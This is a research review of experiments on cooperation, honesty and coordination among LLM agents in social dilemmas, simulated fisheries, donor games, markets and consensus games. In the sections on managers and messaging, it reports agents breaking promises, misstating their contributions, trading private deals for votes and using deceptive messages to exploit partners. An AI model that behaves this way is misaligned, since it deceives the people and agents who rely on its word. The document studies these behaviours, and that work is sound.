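Thinking about the partner helped GPT-4 to coordinate, but Li and Shirado found that more thinking made GPT-4o less cooperative in a social dilemma. They used a one-off public goods game in which four players each keep or contribute their whole endowment and the pot doubles. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it first worked through five or six sub-questions, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen it was 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

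They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Each figure is the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |

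The sub-question experiment is weaker evidence because GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions itself, so they could add a goal as well as extra reasoning. In one published example, the final step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The comparisons between paired models don't have this problem, and the gap between models also appeared over ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740 points, while groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932.

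Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by having seven copies of a model play a public goods game for fifteen rounds. In each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the study adapted. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But OpenAI's o3-mini was a counterexample. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest, though the last increase is uncertain because the researchers ran the highest setting only once.

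Work on newer models doesn't support a general rule either. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models in a twenty-round prisoner's dilemma. The older models' cooperation ranged from 43% of rounds (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). Their successors, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a scripted partner that rewarded cooperation, but in only 18% with one that tried to extort them.

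De Melo and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to give more weight to the partner's strategy, but their figures for individual models show that this change comes from Gemini. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the partner's strategy rose from 0.32 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.86 for Gemini 3, while it stayed near 0.96 for Claude and around 0.7 for GPT. De Melo and colleagues warn that the generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every decision, which the older ones didn't have to do in the main runs.

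Comparisons within a model family come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, and they show little effect. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "Thinking" version 26.5%. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On average, the reasoning variants were no further from the best outcome for the group than the other models.

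Reasoning may instead make models respond more closely to incentives. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), experimenters told models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%. A high score gives a player reason to expect its partner to make the same choice, and the models' choices followed a formal account of that incentive more closely at higher reasoning effort. An agent that responds to incentives will give little in a one-off anonymous game but will cooperate when its partner can reward it later. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models did defect in one-off anonymous games. Responsiveness to incentives would reconcile most of these findings, though not o1-mini's free-riding over fifteen rounds.

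A model's developer predicts how much it cooperates better than reasoning does. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85. Across generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that replaces a model with its successor may therefore get an agent that cooperates much more or much less.

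Overall rates can also hide differences in timing. In the last round of a ten-round game, when the partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Humans typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. De Melo and colleagues similarly found that, in the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. They point out that an opponent who knows which model it faces could time its own defection accordingly.

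### Promises, managers and pay

Groups of agents at work usually have rules and someone in charge. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds such features one at a time to a public goods game. In each of twenty rounds, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them. In the baseline, five copies of one model play without messages or a manager.

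| Model | Rounds with any contribution | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.00 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude's 100% cooperation rate means that it always gave something. On average it gave half of its 20 tokens, which concern for others doesn't easily explain. For each token contributed, an agent loses 0.68 and the other four gain 1.28 in total, so an agent that weights their payoffs at more than about 0.53 times its own should give all 20 tokens, and one that weights them less should give none. Caution in a repeated game could lead to something in between, but steadily giving 10 looks more like a rule of thumb. The prompt also told agents to maximise their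 own earnings, so Qwen may have given nothing because it was following instructions, which a principal might well want.

Public messages increased cooperation in most groups. The average cooperation rate across the six models rose from 59% to 92%. Claude's average contribution doubled to 20 tokens, and Grok's cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 95%. Private messages alone raised the average only to 70% and made Gemini less cooperative than it was with no messages. Across all the experiments, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises (about 19), a far higher rate than any other model's.

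A manager who could punish and reward agents brought Grok to full cooperation but Qwen only to between 56% and 76%, and Qwen kept misstating how much it would give. Cooperation also depended on which models were grouped together. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% for all twenty rounds without a manager. In unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two gradually reduced their contributions towards zero.

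Seyedin and colleagues then changed the incentives around the manager's job. When the manager earned a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok started to offer private deals in return for votes. Claude and Qwen had done so even without a salary, and GPT-4o never did. When the manager's punishments became anonymous, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok went from breaking none of their promises to breaking between 2.0% and 4.3% of them. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that honesty in these models "behaves more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait".

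Changes of 2 to 4 percentage points are weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper reports only five runs of each set-up and no measure of variation. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the baseline but 55.5% in another experiment's no-message condition, which had the same rules. Since apparent repeats can differ this much, the small effects may be noise, though the large ones, such as the manager's effect on Grok, are believable.

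### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent can contribute steadily without considering what its contribution achieves. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for this with a game modelled on climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Players never get their contributions back. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p.

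If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of catastrophe. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2. Below that risk the group does best by contributing nothing, and above it by reaching the target exactly. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent and contributions are lost, so giving isn't justified however much a player values others' payoffs, because nobody benefits.

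The table shows what agents gave at zero risk when each model played with copies of itself, first with the standard prompt and then with one that used neutral wording and stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered. The last two columns cover the standard prompt at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. The best possible average payoff across these levels is 25.5.

| Model | Given at zero risk | Same, with selfish goal | Games reaching target | Average payoff |
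|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models gave away about half their units or more even when there was no risk of catastrophe, so they gained nothing by giving. GPT-5.6 Luna avoided that mistake, but it gave about 20 units at every positive risk, whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or 90%. By comparison, human groups in the original experiment with these rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. A strong dislike of risk could explain giving 20 units at every positive risk, but not giving anything at zero risk.

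In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified which strategy paid more and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet their contributions stayed almost the same. A failure to identify the better-paying strategy therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the models' giving. The standard prompt's moral language, which said that the group "must" reach its target, wasn't the main cause either, because neutral wording alone left contributions at zero risk largely unchanged. Adding the selfish goal reduced them for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then moved from low contributions at low risk (7.7 units) to an equal share at high risk.

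Fixed habits also made groups fragile. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups missed the target by one round's contributions. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When each agent gives exactly an equal share of the target, the group has no margin if one stops contributing. Grok's groups had a large margin because they contributed much more than the target required, but this also left them with little at the end.

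These results come from one game and five models, most of them smaller or non-reasoning versions that companies might choose to run many agents cheaply. The agents had to add up the pool themselves, so poor arithmetic may explain some of the giving after the target had been met, but it can't explain giving at zero risk.

### What messages do

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how messages change the way honest and dishonest agents play. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and each had one of three private instructions. Neutral agents were told to seek their own payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or take advantage of others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for gain. The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program reversed one in ten of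 the agents' choices, so a partner could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

Agents struggle to recover from such accidents when they can't send messages. In one game, two neutral agents copied each other's past defections out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated, until both defected for the rest of the game. When agents could send messages, they could say that they hoped to cooperate next time, and the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after a mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Neutral and benevolent agents almost always kept their word, but deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners learned to stop trusting them.

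In the second game, messages helped a deceptive agent exploit the others. Four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution. Harvesters shared the apples and cleaners got none, but at least two agents had to clean in a typical round to protect the supply. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones without messages, it earned 3.76 apples a round and each of the others earned 2.14. With messages, it earned 7.13 and they each earned 1.38. It promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others did more of the cleaning. They couldn't punish it without also ruining their own harvest. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the exploitation.

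Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's underlying disposition, but they assigned that disposition with a line in the prompt. Seyedin and colleagues didn't assign characters, and Grok went from almost never contributing to almost always contributing once it could talk, which looks like a reversal of its default behaviour. A narrower finding is better supported, that communication helps when agents can withdraw cooperation from a particular liar and can enrich the liar when they can't.

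### How far to trust small games

Language models' training data contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and disguising the game doesn't necessarily prevent them from using familiar strategies. When De Melo and colleagues presented it as a choice between "Project Green" and "Project Blue", Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 still explained their moves as tit-for-tat. To check whether models were responding to the payoffs or repeating a familiar answer, they also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays an agent more whatever its partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were guarding against exploitation, which was pointless in this game. The newer ones always cooperated, which is good evidence that they can tell an easy game from a dilemma, although it doesn't show what they would do in less familiar games.

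Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7. One rewording, which left the rules unchanged, cut Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6. The other three models' contributions barely changed in either test. The length of the game history matters too. In one of the dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25% when given eighty, while Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost always at every length. The models did no explicit reasoning in those runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's results varied widely between repeats.

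*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing this systematically, with seven economic tasks in which only the description changes. People are also sensitive to a game's design. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites an experiment with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. Participants became less generous when they could also take money. But human participants usually keep what they win, whereas a language model can't spend the points, tokens or dollars in a prompt.

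Experimenters therefore have to choose whether to state a goal, and either choice makes the results harder to interpret. If they state none, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, the model has to infer what they want, and it may infer that they want fairness. If they tell it to maximise its earnings, as Seyedin and colleagues did, a low contribution may show only that it follows instructions. The model isn't spending a principal's money in either case, and an agent that gives away half its tokens in a game might refuse to give away half of a client's budget.

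The most direct check is whether a model's play in games predicts how well it works in a team. Kumar and colleagues had their 41 models play six games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Teams wrote more accurate reports if their model made more effort in a "weakest-link" game, where everyone's payoff depends on whoever tries least. Teams whose model held back in a game about joint production did worse. Both results held after controlling for other factors, including measures of general ability, but general ability is difficult to separate from cooperation among models ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

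The weakest-link game is closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone else makes full effort, a selfish player does best to make full effort too, so scores in this game depend on confidence in the others as much as on generosity. Kumar and colleagues give some reason to screen agents with games before deployment, but their clearest predictor of good teamwork is therefore a measure of coordination.

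## Simulated societies: cooperation among many agents over time

Most of the games described so far involve a handful of players and end within twenty rounds. In a simulated society, agents interact for longer, remember earlier dealings and learn about one another's reputations. In some designs, new agents replace them and inherit their advice. Researchers can change one rule, such as who may punish whom, and run the same society again. Longer runs also show how small habits accumulate. For example, if every agent gives back slightly less than it received, a generous group can end up giving almost nothing.

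### A shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early design that later studies reused. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, five agents fish from a shared lake, and the fish they leave double each month, up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the program carries out all five choices at once, and the agents then see how much each one caught. They discuss the results in free text before the fish reproduce. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses permanently. The prompts explain these rules without encouraging restraint or greed.

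Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in scenarios about sheep on a common pasture and factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times in each scenario. The last column would be 120 if the agents used the resource as well as possible for twelve months.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
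| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Llama 3 70B's agents each took 20 units in the first month, which used up the entire stock. Agents running on most of the smaller models did the same or nearly so.

Piatti and colleagues attribute this to poor foresight rather than greed, and over a year restraint can benefit even a selfish agent. When they asked each model separate questions about the resource, the models that most often chose a sustainable amount also had the longest-lasting societies. General ability could also explain this pattern. In another test, they added a line to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Societies then survived four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues describe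 this as moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody does that?" However, the added line also told the agents the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to calculate, so the test can't separate the effect of moral reflection from that of help with arithmetic.

Discussion also reduced overuse of the resource, which rose by about 22% when the four most successful models couldn't talk. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time when it answered alone, but in most conversations the agents agreed on a sustainable limit, and much of their success came from that agreement. Adding a single greedy newcomer made GPT-4o's societies collapse more often. The models did better in the fishing scenario than in those about sheep or pollution, even though the numbers were identical.

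### Generosity across generations

Agents in a fishery meet the same partners every month, so they can repay or punish each other directly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) removed that possibility in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. In their "donor game", twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each. In each round the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice.

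Before deciding, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round. It also sees what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The donor can therefore favour agents that have been generous to others. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, modify those strategies to create their own, and join the next game. Each experiment runs for ten generations. Agents are prompted to finish with as many units as they can.

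Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. In the best runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents ended up with thousands of units on average, compared with hundreds for Gemini 1.5 Flash and tens for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average fell over the generations in all five runs. In a sample of the agents' strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

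Cooperation among Claude agents grew in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to grow, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

The researchers offer several explanations for the differences between models. One is selection. The more generous agents survived in six of the generations in the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Another is that each model tends to alter the advice it inherits in a consistent direction. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. These changes could make generosity rise even if it brought no advantage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated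 Market* (2026) addresses this problem in its own experiment by adding a condition without selection. The cause matters for predicting what happens outside the simulation, because generous agents could spread wherever others reward them if selection drives the change, whereas if altered advice drives it, the outcome depends on which model writes the next strategy.

Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to remove twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and made their society much poorer. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, yet their average wealth rose. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause this gain, but Claude's runs varied so much that chance could also explain part of it.

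### Strategies that compete

An agent can also commit to a complete strategy before it meets any other agent. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write such strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then had GPT-4o convert them into code. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics hiding findings from a colleague, but it stopped objecting when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

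The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. These are the average payoffs per round for the strategies that GPT-4o wrote with the simplest prompt.

| Strategy | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Neutral** | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

In the theory section, agents that always cooperated earned less than the defectors around them. The cooperative strategies here usually avoid this because they resemble tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies, for example, cooperated in only 37% of rounds against aggressive opponents. An aggressive strategy still outscores a cooperative one head to head, 2.09 to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies earn 3.00 each when they play each other.

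Willis and colleagues then let the strategies compete in populations of twelve, where each player met every other player. The program copied one player, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and replaced a random player with the copy. It repeated this until only one attitude was left. In a population with four players of each attitude, the payoffs above give aggressive players about 2.08 a round and cooperative players 2.47. Aggressive players took over in 14% of these populations, well below the 33% expected by chance.

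In a population with eight aggressive players and two players of each of the other two attitudes, all three attitudes earn about 1.94. Aggression then has no advantage or disadvantage, and it took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. The same cooperative strategies can therefore do better than aggressive ones or only as well, depending on how common aggression already is. Claude's aggressive strategies were less effective and took over in only 36% of runs from the same starting majority.

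Aggression generally did better when the program reversed 10% of moves at random. A defection could then be a mistake, so retaliation was harder to justify. With strategies that Claude had criticised and revised, aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose from 16% to 37%.

The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may lean towards cooperation unless told otherwise, perhaps because of how developers fine-tune them, or may not distinguish neutral instructions from cooperative ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that the cooperative leaning persists in newer models, again in populations of twelve. But it reports that Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents and found that newer models made the society's outcomes worse. The later simulation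 changed both the population's size and how strategies spread, so it is unclear which change matters.

### Rules for selfish agents

These experiments mostly vary the agents, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval varies the rules and tells every agent to maximise its own points. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from \$2 to \$5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus \$2, and the other receives the lower price minus \$2.

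Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule, including repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, players change partners but see each new partner's record.

Under the third rule, players can delegate their move to a mediator. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. Two players who delegate then get 2 each, and a player who defects without delegating gets only 1 if the other delegates.

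The fourth rule is a contract that moves points between players according to what they do. If a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, its payoff falls from 3 to 1, so cooperating, which earns 2, becomes the better choice. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The percentages below show the average payoff on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after higher-earning models have become more common.

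| Rule | All six models equally common | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The size of the gaps surprised Tewolde and colleagues because they had proved that each kind of rule can in principle sustain cooperation among selfish players. Reputation did worst because the models didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Information about partners' earlier partners reduced cooperation slightly, whereas Claude's donor-game societies cooperated more when agents could see that far back. The donor-game agents wrote a strategy before play and could learn from successful predecessors, which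 may have helped them use the extra information.

The models also differed in how well they used the rules. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning, earned 85% to 87% of the full cooperative payoff. GPT-5.2 earned 76% and the small Qwen3-30B 58%. GPT-4o earned only 24%, and sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" even after recognising that delegating was best. Contracts raised the group's total payoff, but the models' shares were uneven. Gemini without reasoning earned 114%, more than it could get from everyone cooperating without payments, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude can be overly nice in this setting.

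In CoopEval, with no rule in place, competition drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With repetition, mediators or contracts, competition favoured models that cooperated. This is encouraging for anyone who can choose the rules but not the agents. However, CoopEval's mediators and contracts can detect or control every relevant action, so these games don't include the hidden actions that the theorem on incomplete contracts relies on.

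### A market under attack

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tested a wider set of rules in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and lose 1 utility point for each unit they make. They gain 3 points for each unit they consume of the other two, so they have to trade. They barter with a fixed set of neighbours, and an agent that receives goods in a trade can keep them without handing over its own. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, which discourages hoarding. Agents can send private and public messages under every rule.

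The researchers tell agents in the prompt that they have no loyalty to others and no obligation to cooperate, so the incentives to cooperate come entirely from the market's rules. They leave combining good rules with prosocial agents to future work. They also added programmed defectors: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table shows the average honest trader's total utility over the rounds shown.

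| Rule added to messages | Rounds 1–50 (no defectors) | Rounds 151–200 (16 defectors) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court for complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
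| Sanctions paid for by agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat, and the service was free. Contracts had been the most effective rule in CoopEval, but here they did worse than having no added rule. The market completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without any added rule. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they rejected or ignored many. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 points. A rule that works in a one-step game can evidently hinder agents more than it helps them when they need it hundreds of times.

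In the market without added rules, honest traders still made a steady profit when almost half the population were defectors. They could remember who had cheated them and had other neighbours to trade with. This was surprising given the study's premise that unconstrained selfish agents drift towards defection.

In a second experiment, the researchers added saboteurs, also running on DeepSeek-V3, to the mediated market. The most damaging version reduced honest traders' utility by 13.3%. It cited real trades and added false claims about the traders' motives, which honest agents couldn't check. The first, naive version raised honest traders' utility by 14%. The researchers think those saboteurs accidentally gave others more chances to trade. Since each condition had only one run, the increase could also be due to chance, and the smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. The mediator's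 lead and the poor results of paid sanctions are more convincing.

Rules can also help where the main obstacle is fear. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated three financial situations in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, including a bank with fifteen depositors. The bank survives if enough of them leave their money in, but each withdrawal forces it to sell assets at a discount, which gives the others more reason to withdraw. This resembles the stag hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile only if others cooperate too. Across seven recent models, 77% of the banks failed, compared with 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members bound themselves to leave their money in.

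Paying depositors to stay was less effective than letting them organise themselves. For lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, the best rule was an unpaid agreement proposed by the borrower. Commitments worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. In the condition without rules, agents couldn't communicate or see one another's individual choices, so part of the benefit may come from better information. Fu and colleagues also chose the numbers so that either success or failure was possible, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for real banks.

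### Agreement without concern for others

Large groups of agents can come to share an opinion even when none of them gains from it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, labelled with single letters. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions and asked which it would support. The agents had no memory and received no payoff, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

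Most models tended to join the majority, and one formula described nearly all of them. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 chooses it with a probability of about 55%, which pulls the group back towards an even split. With β = 1 the probability is about 60%, and the majority stays roughly as it is. With β = 3 it is about 77%, so the majority grows.

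To reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, a group needs a β of at least about half the natural logarithm of its size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement breaks down at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

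*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to perception. According to the paper, models recognise a clear majority in a list of any length but struggle to detect a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues found no comparable decline when they asked models simply to count, so perhaps models can count a long list but don't when the prompt asks only for an opinion.

None of this requires agents to give any weight to others' payoffs, because there are no payoffs. Conformity is enough, and it works just as well when the majority is wrong. In the news report *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said that conformity alone could lead a population of individually well-aligned agents into a stable but misaligned state. He also cautioned that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

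### New partners, copies and invented payoffs

Agents that cooperate in one simulation may fail to cooperate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that tested this. The contest used Concordia, a platform for simulations in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the small model Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the surrounding code, which handled memory, calculation and prompts. They could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 new ones.

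The scenarios included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In some tests, an agent joined a group of strangers as a "visitor" and had to fit in with their customs. In others, copies of the agent made up most of the group as "residents" and had to deal with a minority of outsiders. The organisers included some partners that offered no real opportunity for cooperation, so an agent that cooperated with everyone could lose out.

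The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. A current model would probably score higher than Gemma 2 9B, but given the drop between practice and test, developers who test their agents only with familiar partners may overestimate how well those agents cooperate.

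Many simulated societies consist entirely of copies of one model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which repeated GovSim, used five instances of the same model in each simulation. The donor game used twelve copies and the marketplace eighteen, and in Fu and colleagues' simulations one model played every role. Such copies may agree only because they run the same calculation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that real populations are far more likely to mix models. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, whether contributions lasted depended on which models shared a group, so cooperation among copies is weak evidence of how agents from competing companies would behave together.

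The experimenter also decides whose payoffs count. GovSim scores a society by how long its resource lasts and how much its agents harvest. It doesn't include customers, who might pay more for fish when the agents agree to catch less. In one Concordia scenario, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. Joining the strike counts as cooperation in the contest, but a company would call it collusion if its own software agents joined forces against it in the same way.

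## Team tasks: whether willing agents coordinate well

An agent in a social dilemma gains by holding back, but in much ordinary teamwork it does not. Forwarding a document to a colleague takes almost no effort, so an agent with even slight concern for the team should do it. If agents still work badly together on tasks like this, making them more generous may not help much.

### When helping is free

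*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents on such a task. Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. At the start, each agent holds a different part of the company's 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. An agent earns revenue only from tasks it submits itself, but the researchers tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

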